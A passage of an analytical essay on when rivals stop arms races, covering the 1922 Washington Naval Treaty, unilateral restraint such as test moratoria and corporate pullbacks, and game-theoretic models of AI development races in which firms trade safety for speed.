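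The ratio of American to Japanese strength was harder to settle because each navy wanted to be able to win a war against the other in the western Pacific, and no ratio could satisfy both. The Japanese navy calculated that it needed 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength to win. American naval planners had reached much the same figure and therefore insisted on 60 per cent.

The negotiators got round this by limiting bases as well as ships. Article XIX froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the American ones in the Philippines and Guam, British Hong Kong, and Japanese Formosa. Hawaii, Singapore and the main islands of Japan were exempt. A fleet is weaker when it has to fight thousands of miles from a proper base, so the 60 per cent ratio was less dangerous for Japan than it looked. Hughes gave up little, because the United States wasn't going to build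 large fortifications there at the time anyway. By Jervis's reasoning, such a freeze makes cooperation easier, because a country whose rival cheats is in less danger.

### How each could see that the others had stopped

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each power had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, when it laid the keel and when it finished the ship, along with her dimensions and displacement. To scrap a ship, a navy had to remove or destroy the guns, ammunition and fire-control equipment, and either the side armour or the engines, within six months. It had to sink her, break her up or convert her permanently into a target within eighteen months.

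Governments could check most of this through their naval attachés, as they had before 1914, because only a few yards could build a battleship. The treaty let a power start building a new ship when an old one was 17 years old and replace the old one at 20, which implies that building took about three years. A navy that broke the halt would therefore have given its rivals about three years' warning, in which they could begin ships of their own. Cheating would have gained it little, which made a promise to stop much easier to believe.

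A ship's weight was harder to judge than the number of ships, because the limits excluded fuel and an attaché had no way to weigh a battleship. Hughes had also proposed a ban on making parts for a ship before a government had authorised it. That would have addressed Grey's worry about stockpiled turrets, but the final rules left it out.

### What made agreement possible

American wealth was probably the main reason Britain and Japan came to terms. Austen Chamberlain, the British chancellor of the exchequer, had little doubt that the United States would outstrip Britain in a race. When Katō asked senior naval officers in Tokyo about the ratio, they answered that 70 per cent was "absolutely mandatory" but that the success of the conference was "absolutely imperative", because Japan obviously could not match American numbers. They accepted less than 70 per cent. Britain and Japan both knew that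 a race would leave them worse off than an unequal agreement.

The United States expected to win the race and could afford to, but gave it up because Congress did not want to spend the money. The American threat to outbuild everyone worked because Britain and Japan believed it, and Congress's willingness to pay was never tested.

Costlow concludes from the pressure on budgets that arms control mostly ratifies decisions that governments have already made. Katō's wish to drop the eight-eight plan supports him. But Katō was still waiting for an occasion to drop it and had not done so while rivals were building. Yards were still working on the American ships in November 1921. Without the treaty, some of the cuts would probably have come anyway, but later and after more ships had been launched.

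The end of the alliance between Britain and Japan also helped. It was twenty years old and due for renewal, and the United States objected to it. Under Hughes's ratio of 10:10:6, the allies' combined fleets would have exceeded the American fleet by 16 to 10, so parity with Britain would not have reassured an American admiral who had to plan against both. In a separate treaty that replaced the alliance, the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's Pacific possessions. France and Italy joined the naval treaty partly because Britain did not want to be the only European power with limits on its fleet.

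The Americans were also reading Japan's cables. A codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley, later known as the Black Chamber, had broken the Japanese delegation's cipher, and on 28 November it intercepted the delegation's instructions from Tokyo. According to *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985), the delegates were to avoid a clash and ask for a ratio of 10:7. If that failed, they could fall back to 10:6.5, and then to 10:6 if Japan kept the *Mutsu* and won limits on Pacific fortifications. They were to avoid accepting 10:6 without those conditions if possible.

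*The Black Chamber* (NSA, 2021), a short history by the American codebreaking agency, rates the decrypts as of "mixed importance" but credits them with helping to push Japan to its minimum. Markle thinks they mainly confirmed a plan that Hughes had already settled and hardly changed. The outcome supports Markle's view, because Japan got its third position, with the *Mutsu* and the fortifications clause, rather than its fourth. Hughes could have learned from the cables that it was safe to hold out for 60 per cent. But the cables don't explain why Japan was so eager for an agreement, and the American ambassador in Tokyo was also reporting that eagerness.

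### The ships it left out

Hughes had also wanted to limit smaller ships. His proposal allowed the United States and Britain each 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, with Japan again at 60 per cent. He did not try to limit naval aircraft, because commercial aircraft were too easy to adapt for military use. The treaty did not limit submarines, and it capped the size of cruisers, at 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, but not their number. The lack of a limit on cruiser numbers suited Britain, which needed cruisers to protect long sea routes.

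Competition moved to the ships the treaty didn't count. Japan built heavy cruisers that were faster and better armed than American ones, and its navy intended them to replace the battleships it could not have. The naval historian Stephen Roskill, whom Costlow quotes, thought the conference had "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of cruisers. Destroyers, submarines and aircraft carriers also improved. The treaty had let each power build two large carriers from hulls it would otherwise have scrapped.

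The shift to cruisers undid only part of the saving. The largest cruiser the treaty allowed weighed less than a third as much as the largest battleship it allowed, and less than a quarter as much as each of the four Hood-class ships that Britain cancelled. A government could build several cruisers and still spend less than it would have on the cancelled ships.

President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy stayed away, and Britain and the United States could not agree about cruisers. But in London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on all three types. They and the other Washington signatories also agreed not to start building replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). This extended the ten-year halt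 to fifteen years, though France and Italy kept some exceptions.

### Why Japan left

The unequal ratio angered part of the Japanese navy from the start. On the day Japan accepted it, Katō Kanji, a senior naval officer, shouted in tears that war with America had begun. Katō Tomosaburō overruled such men at Washington, but he died in 1923, and by 1930 the treaty's opponents in the navy were openly challenging it. Japan had also moved into Manchuria less than ten years after the conference, and its aims in China were no longer compatible with the promises made alongside the naval limits.

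Their case had become stronger in one respect. Maurer and Maurer explain that Japan's naval leaders no longer thought American wealth decisive, because the Great Depression had turned Americans inward and Congress seemed unwilling to pay for a large navy. The treaty set no penalty for leaving, so a departing power had to fear only that the others would start building again, and by the 1930s Japan doubted that they would.

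In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. Under Article XXIII, one power's notice ended the treaty for all of them, so it expired on 31 December 1936. Japan also walked out of a new conference in London, where Britain, the United States and France signed another treaty in March 1936. The new treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit and reduced guns to 14 inches, but the gun limit, according to the copy in the National Library of New Zealand, depended on the other Washington powers joining, which Japan did not do.

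### Restraint or weakness?

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) presents the treaties as an instructive example of mutual benefit. Under them, three navies that had been building as fast as they could afford scrapped or cancelled 66 capital ships and began almost no new ones for well over a decade. Nobody had achieved anything comparable before 1914.

Critics answer that the treaty hurt Britain and the United States in 1941. According to Costlow, Congress was reluctant to fund new ships because the next treaty might limit them or require scrapping them, and the United States often failed to build even what the treaty allowed. In Britain, the hope of further cuts made it awkward for the Admiralty to ask for more carriers or aircraft. Meanwhile, Japan built steadily. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 argued for attacking soon, because the American navy would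 overtake Japan's after the following autumn.

The paper is good evidence that late American rearmament tempted Japan to strike, but weaker evidence against the treaty. The treaty's limits can't explain why a navy stayed below them, and Britain had already begun to assume in 1919, before anyone had proposed a treaty, that it would not fight a great war for ten years. The Depression and American isolationism would have held back spending in any case. The expectation of further limits probably reduced spending more, but it is hard to say by how much.

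Katō Tomosaburō gave the treaty's critics a better argument. During the conference he warned Tokyo that a race would leave Japan with less than the 60 per cent it was being offered. He also told colleagues that Japan would benefit from holding the stronger powers to the ratio. If he was right, the treaty kept the United States from outbuilding Japan. But a race would have helped the democracies only if Congress had paid for it throughout the 1920s. Congress would not fund a fleet up to the treaty's limits, so it probably would not have funded one far beyond them.

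The critics' case is strongest for the years when the treaty was ending. After Japan left the London conference, Franklin Roosevelt's administration held back American shipbuilding in the hope of drawing Japan into new talks, but Japan kept building. Hughes had refused to offer such unilateral restraint in 1921. When Roosevelt changed policy in the late 1930s, he ordered a fleet far larger than Japan could match, much as Katō had foreseen. By then Japan had a head start, and it attacked before most of those ships were ready.

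## What happened to states and firms that held back alone?

Hughes would scrap American battleships only if Britain and Japan scrapped theirs too. Forty years later Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, argued that a state could safely go first if it began with a small concession. He called his method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a limited concession, carries it out and invites its rival to match it. If the rival does, the next concession can be larger.

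Osgood thought this could work because the United States and the Soviet Union were already copying each other's military moves, and he hoped they would copy peaceful ones as readily. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he suggested that the United States might withdraw from some foreign bases, or make its early warning system work in both directions to show that it did not intend to strike first.

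He set out his conditions in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes six of them. The side that goes first should:

- take bigger risks only as its rival responds
- vary its steps, in different places and in fields such as science, trade and law as well as arms
- keep its rival from predicting the next step before the announcement
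- sincerely intend to reduce tension
- announce each step publicly before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy, and explicitly invite a response
- carry on for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at once or trouble breaks out elsewhere.

Harvard's Belfer Center adds that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the United States, but large enough to convince its adversary that something had changed. It is hard to do both, because a step that Washington can undo in a week risks little if Moscow ignores it, but also gives Moscow little reason to be impressed.

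In the 1960s the sociologist Horowitz objected in *Unilateral Initiatives* that the strategy assumed the Soviet Union was willing and able to follow. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, cited in Bidgood's article on GRIT, objects that the temptation to cheat grows as the steps get larger, so a rival's good behaviour over small things does not guarantee good behaviour over big ones. A rival that means to cheat would do best to match every small step and wait for a larger one. By 1980 Osgood had extended his list to ten conditions, with much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first.

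### Three halts to nuclear testing

When Osgood gave his talk in October 1961, the Soviet Union had just ended a long pause in nuclear testing. In March 1958 it had offered to stop if the United States and Britain did too. According to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), the halt began seven months later, after many hurried tests, and lasted nearly three years. No treaty required it, though the governments were trying to negotiate one. They were unsure how to verify a treaty, and American leaders were under pressure at home to resume testing.

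On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. It held more than 40 tests in about two months, including one of over fifty megatons, which the Hoover Institution calls the largest nuclear explosion ever. According to *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, American officials later estimated that the Soviets had been preparing the logistics since the spring, and thought they had continued design work vigorously since 1958. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. The Harvard Crimson reported that President Kennedy wanted the atmospheric tests mainly to develop a defence against missiles.

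The Soviet Union had also gone without tests for almost three years, so it took advantage of the American halt only at the end, by preparing in secret and choosing when to resume. Although nobody could hide a large atmospheric explosion, the preparations were much easier to hide. By contrast, a navy that broke the Washington treaty would have given its rivals about three years' warning. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, worried that even a test ban treaty would not stop the Soviet Union from preparing for another series of tests.

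In January 1963, President Kennedy ruled out another indefinite moratorium on nuclear testing (Kennedy 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). But on 10 June, in a speech at American University, he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The Soviet Union also refrained from atmospheric tests, and within ten days of the speech the two governments agreed on a hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

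This was the quickest success for Osgood's method, though Kennedy may not have been following it. Kennedy's papers list copies of Osgood's book, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The concession was also small, since neither country had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962 and the United States could go on testing underground. Khrushchev had already agreed to new talks in Moscow, which Kennedy announced in the same speech. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes Khrushchev as desperate to escape the cost of the arms race. Kennedy's promise probably made an agreement easier to reach, but Khrushchev was already looking for one.

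The thaw slowed that autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied it, thought the Soviet response had been almost too good, because the Soviets began to offer initiatives of their own, which the United States had to match or refuse. West Germany also objected, and an American election was approaching.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and renewed the halt several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains why the Reagan administration did not join the halt.

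The United States was building a new generation of nuclear weapons, while Soviet modernization had slowed. Reagan said the Soviet Union had finished its tests and wanted to stop the Americans from catching up. Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev was trying to obstruct Reagan's planned missile defence. A 1986 Soviet document gives this some support, since it discusses how limits on testing could hold back American work on space weapons. Others remembered 1961 and did not want to be fooled again. Gorbachev had also told Reagan about the halt privately only a day before announcing it, which made it look like propaganda.

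Gorbachev's halt to Soviet nuclear testing revived the subject but did not stop American tests, and a more tactful approach would probably not have changed that. Reagan concluded in December 1985 that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. His government wanted to test regardless of what the Soviet Union did, which is close to what Oye calls Deadlock. It did offer to let Soviet experts measure a test in Nevada, and in 1988 the two countries measured each other's explosions, which helped them ratify two older treaties in 1990.

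### Germs that one side gave up

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, including those that only incapacitate, and limited American work to defence. The United States began destroying its stocks in 1971 and later invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility.

Nixon gave up little that his generals wanted when he renounced biological weapons. Field trials had convinced the army that a large biological attack could work, but the president's scientific advisers considered the weapons slow, unreliable and of little use on a battlefield. The United States kept its chemical and nuclear weapons. Nixon also faced protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and his officials worried that biological weapons would spread to countries that could not afford nuclear ones.

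Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons worked as a diplomatic opening. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but by August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that it might accept a separate ban on biological ones. A year later the two governments published identical drafts. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's decision.

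Holding back alone failed to stop the Soviet programme. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its work on biological weapons, much of it under an outwardly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

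Soviet officers may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Sergei Rogov, who headed a Russian institute for the study of the United States, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances, whatever proof the Americans offered. If he is right, fear may have been one motive, but it doesn't excuse the Soviet Union for signing a ban and then breaking it. The American nuclear arsenal limited what the Soviet Union could gain from its biological weapons, but people living near the laboratories were still in danger.

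### Bush and Gorbachev

The largest response came in 1991. In August, hardliners in Moscow detained Gorbachev for three days, and American leaders worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove those on surface ships and attack submarines. It would also take its bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but intended to go ahead either way.

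Gorbachev answered on 5 October. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, and to take short-range weapons off ships. He also took 503 long-range missiles off alert and stopped nuclear testing for a year. Bush and Yeltsin announced further cuts in January 1992.

Bush followed some of Osgood's advice and avoided Gorbachev's mistake of 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev first, and Bush telephoned him before going on television. Many senior Soviet officials still doubted that the offer was genuine. The savings may have helped to persuade them, as a Soviet official estimated that the October measures would save about 11 billion roubles, a significant part of the military budget.

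The Americans had reasons to cut anyway. Bush wanted to reduce the budget deficit. The navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, told NATO's secretary general that one of the missiles Bush was cancelling was "a terrible program". Both countries had largely finished modernizing their nuclear forces. No treaty ever covered the short-range weapons, and Russia did not take up all of Bush's proposals, but the two countries made deep cuts much faster than negotiators could have managed.

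Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and again in 1991, making much the same offer to the United States each time. The United States kept testing after the first halt. After the second, which Yeltsin extended, Congress passed a law to suspend American tests, and Bush signed it in October 1992. Bidgood and Revill cite the physicist Frank von Hippel's view that the Soviet halt prompted the bill, and say that the American moratorium has lasted ever since. By 1992 the Cold War was over and the United States had much less use for new warheads.

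### A promise about satellites

In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles. A Russian test the previous November had scattered more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The United States could still test such missiles without destroying a satellite, and it could keep the ability to destroy one, which it had last used in 2008. It owned many of the satellites that debris might hit, so it had an interest in stopping destructive tests even if it expected to fight in space.

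US allies were the easiest to persuade, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution supporting the commitment. By late 2023, 54 companies in 17 countries had endorsed it. But Russia and China responded negatively, and by 2026 the other major space powers still had not matched it. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, suggests that Russia and China are more likely to oppose a sensible measure when the United States proposes it. He would prefer that countries outside the rivalry propose such measures, which would mean giving up Osgood's idea that the rival should see who made the concession.

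### Cigarettes and faces

Holding back looks riskier for companies than for states because companies can lose customers. In February 2014 CVS, one of the two largest pharmacy chains in the United States, said it would stop selling tobacco, and it stopped that September. It expected to lose about $2 billion in sales a year, or roughly 1.6 per cent of its 2013 revenue. Walgreens, its main rival, kept selling cigarettes.

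When CVS stopped selling cigarettes, smokers could still buy them at other shops, so its decision is a good test of the replaceability argument, the claim that abstaining changes nothing because someone else will do the same thing. In a 2017 study of household purchases in the American Journal of Public Health, Polinski and colleagues, researchers at CVS, found that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38 per cent more likely to stop buying them. In states where CVS had a large share of the pharmacy market, total cigarette purchases fell by about 1 per cent over eight months. Most of the lost sales therefore probably went to other shops, but not all of them. The company had an interest in a favourable result, though the effect it reported was small.

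CVS also stood to gain from dropping cigarettes. It was becoming a health care company, with clinics in its shops and contracts to manage drug benefits for employers and insurers, and selling cigarettes made it harder to present itself as one. Walgreens had similar ambitions and kept its cigarettes, so the business case for stopping cannot have been overwhelming.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM told members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. The day after Amazon's announcement, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law.

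Amazon and Microsoft acted within three days of IBM, but all three companies were facing the same protests, and the other two might have acted without it. They also promised less than IBM, which left a line of business, while they restricted only sales to the police. Microsoft said that it was not selling to American police departments anyway. Specialists such as Clearview AI, for which facial recognition was the whole business, kept selling to the police. CNBC reported at the time that facial recognition had not brought IBM significant revenue. IBM's promise was also limited to "general-purpose" facial recognition, which left it some room, and in 2023 The Verge reported that it had won a British government contract for a system that included matching faces.

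| Who held back | Cost borne | Rival's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, United States and Britain, nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Nearly three years without tests | Each side held back until the Soviet Union resumed | Collapse without warning |
| United States, atmospheric tests, 1963 | Low, since underground tests continued | Soviet Union also refrained | Treaty within two months |
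| United States, biological weapons, 1969 | Low military value | Soviet Union signed a ban, then secretly expanded its programme | Treaty without compliance |
| Soviet Union, all nuclear tests, 1985–87 | 19 months without tests | United States tested more than 20 times | No joint halt, but later progress on verification |
| United States, short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Large numbers of weapons, many of them unwanted | Soviet Union announced similar cuts in eight days | Deep cuts without a treaty |
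| United States, destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low | Russia and China opposed the measure | UN resolution, but no match from the main rivals |
| CVS, tobacco, 2014 | About $2 billion a year in sales | Walgreens kept selling | Small fall in cigarette purchases |
| IBM, facial recognition, 2020 | Little revenue | Amazon and Microsoft limited police use, while specialists kept selling | Police could still buy the technology |

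### Why some rivals followed

Rivals followed when they had their own reasons to stop. Khrushchev wanted relief from the cost of the arms race in 1963, and Gorbachev needed to save money in 1991. The Reagan administration did not follow because it wanted to test nuclear weapons, and Clearview AI did not because it had no other business. Bidgood and Revill suggest that restraint has a better chance when both sides are at a similar stage of modernization, especially if weapons development has levelled off. A state that has just finished its own programme may think its offer to stop is generous, but a rival halfway through will see it as a trick.

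A state can safely give up something worthless, because a rival that carries on gains little, but doing so is a poor signal, as the Americans thought when they suspected that Gorbachev had finished his tests. Bidgood and Revill therefore advise states that want a response to give up something valuable in a way that is difficult to reverse. Osgood, however, wanted each step to be reversible so that a state could protect itself if the rival cheated. The American cuts of 1991 partly met both conditions, because the United States destroyed weapons it would have been slow to replace but still had thousands of others.

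Being able to resume a programme protects a state that holds back only if it can restart about as fast as its rival. In 1961 the Soviet Union had prepared a large series of atmospheric nuclear tests, and the United States had not. Britain ran less risk when it cut its battleship programme in 1906, because its shipyards built ships faster than Germany's.

Being able to see what a rival was doing mattered most when the rival had a reason to cheat. The United States could detect atmospheric nuclear tests, so the Soviet Union could not have secretly broken the 1963 ban on them. A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, and the United States' offer to show its own laboratories did nothing to open Soviet ones. The two countries had no agreed inspections for their 1991 cuts to tactical nuclear weapons either, but both governments wanted to get rid of many of these weapons. India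 and Pakistan have likewise kept to separate moratoriums on nuclear testing since 1998, despite repeated crises and without a treaty between them.

### The cases nobody tried

Most of the states and firms in the table gave up little by holding back, probably because governments and companies are more willing to stop alone when they have little to lose. The record therefore contains few attempts at the kind of restraint that people usually call impossible. PIMCO, which stopped managing new CDOs, was likewise a large firm with plenty of other business.

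If states hold back alone mainly when they would sacrifice little, their record can make restraint look more successful than it would usually be. As an invented example, suppose states have 100 occasions to hold back alone, and would sacrifice little on 20 of them and a lot on 80. Restraint works 80 per cent of the time when the sacrifice is small and 20 per cent of the time when it is large. States try it on 15 of the small-sacrifice occasions and 5 of the others. A historian would find 13 successes in 20 attempts and might conclude that restraint works 65 per cent of the time. If states had tried it on all 100 occasions, it would have worked 32 per cent of the time.

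A rival's response can be misleading in the same way. States may go first when they already have signs that the rival wants to stop, as Kennedy did in 1963. The rival's next step then looks like a response, though it might have come anyway. But a unilateral step that leads to a treaty may be remembered only as part of the treaty, which would hide some successes.

It is not always clear whether a state has chosen to hold back. In 2019, as a treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles was ending, Russia promised not to deploy any until the United States did, and it kept the moratorium until August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, who also contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks this slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat. But he acknowledges that Russia may have held back because it lacked the technology and factories to build the missiles in significant numbers.

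## When do models and experiments predict that rivals will stop?

States and firms have rarely held back alone when they stood to lose a lot by it, so there are too few cases to tell how often that would work. Economists have tried to answer the question with models of races in which every competitor knows the danger, and other researchers have paid volunteers to play a race game. The models give exact answers, which depend heavily on the assumptions.

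### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of an AI race. Several teams of differing skill compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The less safety the winner has kept, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The danger can rise when more teams take part or when teams know more about their rivals' capabilities.

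A simplified case shows why. Two teams each have a random skill level and choose a safety level, both between 0 and 1. The team with the higher value of skill minus safety wins, and the chance of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's safety level. Each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If both teams know both skill levels, the weaker team will give up as much safety as it needs to win. The stronger team can be sure of staying ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead in skill. That lead averages one third, so the stronger team's safety level does too, and the average chance of a disaster is 67 per cent. If neither team knows any skill level, including its own, each chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent. The risk is lower because teams that are almost level don't know it. If they did, they would give up nearly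 all their safety to stay ahead.

With five teams, the average gap between the best two shrinks to one sixth. The chance of a disaster rises to 83 per cent if the teams know one another's skill, and to 80 per cent if they don't.

The teams in this model choose once, at the same time. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the model therefore can't address whether a team would notice a rival slowing down and respond. Their own model, revised in July 2026, centers on that question. In it, knowing more about a rival usually makes the race safer.

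### Where two firms would stop

Fudenberg and Koh model two identical firms that advance their technology at the same steady speed until each stops for good at a date it chooses, called its stopping time. Each firm earns a flow profit (money per unit of time) that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate, which Abreu and Brunnermeier applied to a bubble bursting, here applies to a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

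In this model, the only danger comes from advancing beyond what any firm has reached, as if a fatal threshold lay somewhere ahead of the leading firm. Once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have already built.

Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue for another month. If continuing would permanently raise its profits by 3 per cent, and the chance of a disaster that month is 2 per cent, it gains by continuing. If the chance is 4 per cent, it should stop. In general, the firm should stop once the proportional gain in profit from another month no longer exceeds the hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster in that month. Its patience doesn't matter, because the gain and the possible loss both apply to all of its future profits.

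This rule sets a lower and an upper limit on how far the technology will go. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced, leaving the firm effectively a monopolist. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from advancing, so a firm whose rival has advanced has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist does. Whichever firm stops last will therefore reach at least the lower limit.

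The upper limit is the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival would stay at its present technology. This belief is too optimistic while both firms are racing, because a rival that keeps advancing takes some of the profit. If stopping is the better choice even under this belief, it is also the better choice for a firm that has realistic expectations and can end the race.

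Each firm can do that, as long as its rival sees immediately that it has stopped. The rival is then in the same position as the firm in the monthly example and, under the rule, stops too. So a firm that stops at the upper limit ends the race with the firms level. If it continued, it could do no better than it would against a frozen rival, and even that is worse than stopping.

These limits can be far apart, as one of the paper's examples shows. If the unit of time is a year, the market open to a firm grows at a rate of 0.3 a year as its technology improves, and a one-year lead gives it 73 per cent of the customers. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4 a year. If it stayed at 0.2, the chance of a disaster over a year would be 18 per cent.

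When the firms are level, advancing raises a firm's profit by 0.8 a year, of which 0.3 comes from the growing market and 0.5 from winning customers from its rival. The upper limit is therefore when the hazard rate reaches 0.8, after about three and a half years. A monopolist gains fewer customers as its lead grows, so it would stop after 1.9 years. If the firms could bind themselves to stop on the same day, neither would win customers from the other, and advancing would raise each firm's profit by only the 0.3 a year that comes from market growth.

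| Stopping point | Years of racing | Chance of a disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best common date for the two firms | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

An equilibrium is a set of plans in which no firm would gain by changing only its own plan. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for these numbers, both firms go to the upper limit. The firms stop there without any agreement, but by then a disaster has probably happened.

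The rivals don't stop together earlier because the game is a prisoner's dilemma until the upper limit. After that it is a stag hunt, and they can coordinate on stopping because they see each other stop. An agreement would be most valuable between one year and three and a half years, when it would also need enforcement. Even the best common stopping date doesn't take into account any harm to the public.

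### When a firm can't see its rival stop

A firm may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped. Until it does, it keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger remains. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which the firms race until a disaster occurs, though there are still equilibria in which they stop.

In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard rate is a constant 1 a year, which means a 63 per cent chance of a disaster within a year. If each firm learned instantly that the other had stopped, both would stop immediately. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years on average. Stopping together is worth more than eight times as much to the firms as racing forever, so a firm will stop even if there is only a small chance that its rival hears early. If the hazard rate is 0.6, this threshold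 for the average delay falls to seven years.

When news travels quickly but not instantly, each firm wants the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second ends up slightly ahead. The firms may therefore race somewhat past the upper limit. Under fairly general conditions, the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as news travels faster.

Suppose each firm is either rational or a type that never stops, and neither knows which the other is. If each thinks the other is unlikely enough to be rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both are rational.

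Faster news about a rival can make firms less likely to stop. Suppose two firms expect each other to stop today. Each is tempted to keep going until it hears that the other has stopped. If the news is slow, continuing until it arrives is dangerous, because the firm's own progress may cause the disaster. If the news is fairly quick, continuing adds little danger, so neither firm stops. If the news is very quick, a firm can risk stopping first, since a rational rival will soon see this and follow.

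In the example with a hazard rate of 1, suppose each firm believes there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational.

| Average delay before a firm hears that its rival has stopped | What rational firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 28 months | Stop together at once, or race until a disaster |
| About 7 to 28 months | Only race until a disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | Stop first and expect a rational rival to follow, though a race is still possible |

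A government that cut the delay from three years to one would therefore remove the firms' only chance of stopping. But this happens only when the chance that a rival is rational is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Above that range, faster detection never rules out stopping. With a hazard rate of 0.6, the range moves to between about 34 and 42 per cent, so the problem isn't confined to extreme distrust. Even so, this result is a better argument for making detection very fast than for leaving it slow.

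The effect of information also depends on what it reveals. In the 2016 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, so they can work out how much safety they must give up to win. Here, firms learn that a rival has stopped, which gives them a reason to stop as well. An inspector who reported both kinds of information might make a race safer or more dangerous.

### When the assumptions fail

The upper limit assumes that stopping is irreversible. Scrapping a battleship is nearly irreversible, but a halt to nuclear tests can be reversed, as the Soviet Union showed by resuming them in 1961. If firms can start again, a firm that sees its rival stop can't be sure the race is over. Fudenberg and Koh, who are still working on this case, say that threats to resume could then keep a race going past the upper limit. The same threats could also lead firms to stop earlier, if each holds back for fear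 of restarting the race.

To stop in time, the firms must also know the hazard rate. In the example with the growing market, suppose both firms think the rate starts at 0.1 a year when it actually starts at 0.2. Even if they follow the stopping rule perfectly, they will race for 5.2 years instead of 3.5, and the chance of a disaster will rise from 78 to 97 per cent.

Another assumption is that the danger ends when the firms stop. If they keep facing the level of risk they have reached, stopping only prevents a further increase. A firm then stops when the proportional gain from advancing is no greater than the yearly rise in the hazard rate divided by the sum of the interest rate and the hazard rate.

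Suppose that the interest rate is 5 per cent and that another year of progress would raise profits by 5 per cent and the hazard rate by one percentage point. A firm that already faces a hazard rate of 10 per cent stops, because the added hazard divided by the sum of the interest and hazard rates (0.01/0.15) is 6.7 per cent, which exceeds the 5 per cent gain in profits. At a hazard rate of 30 per cent, the result is 2.9 per cent (0.01/0.35), so the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. A higher level of danger prolongs the race here, whereas in their main model more danger always shortens it.

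The argument for the upper limit also works with more than two firms, provided they can all see one another stop. The assumption that the firms are identical matters more than their number. If one firm gained more from each advance, it would go on after the other had stopped, and the more cautious firm could no longer end the race.

The prediction also depends on the assumption that only the leader creates danger. If a close follower also created danger, a firm that stopped would make the race safer for the others, which Fudenberg and Koh suspect might encourage them to continue for longer.

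### How much of the speed comes from rivalry?

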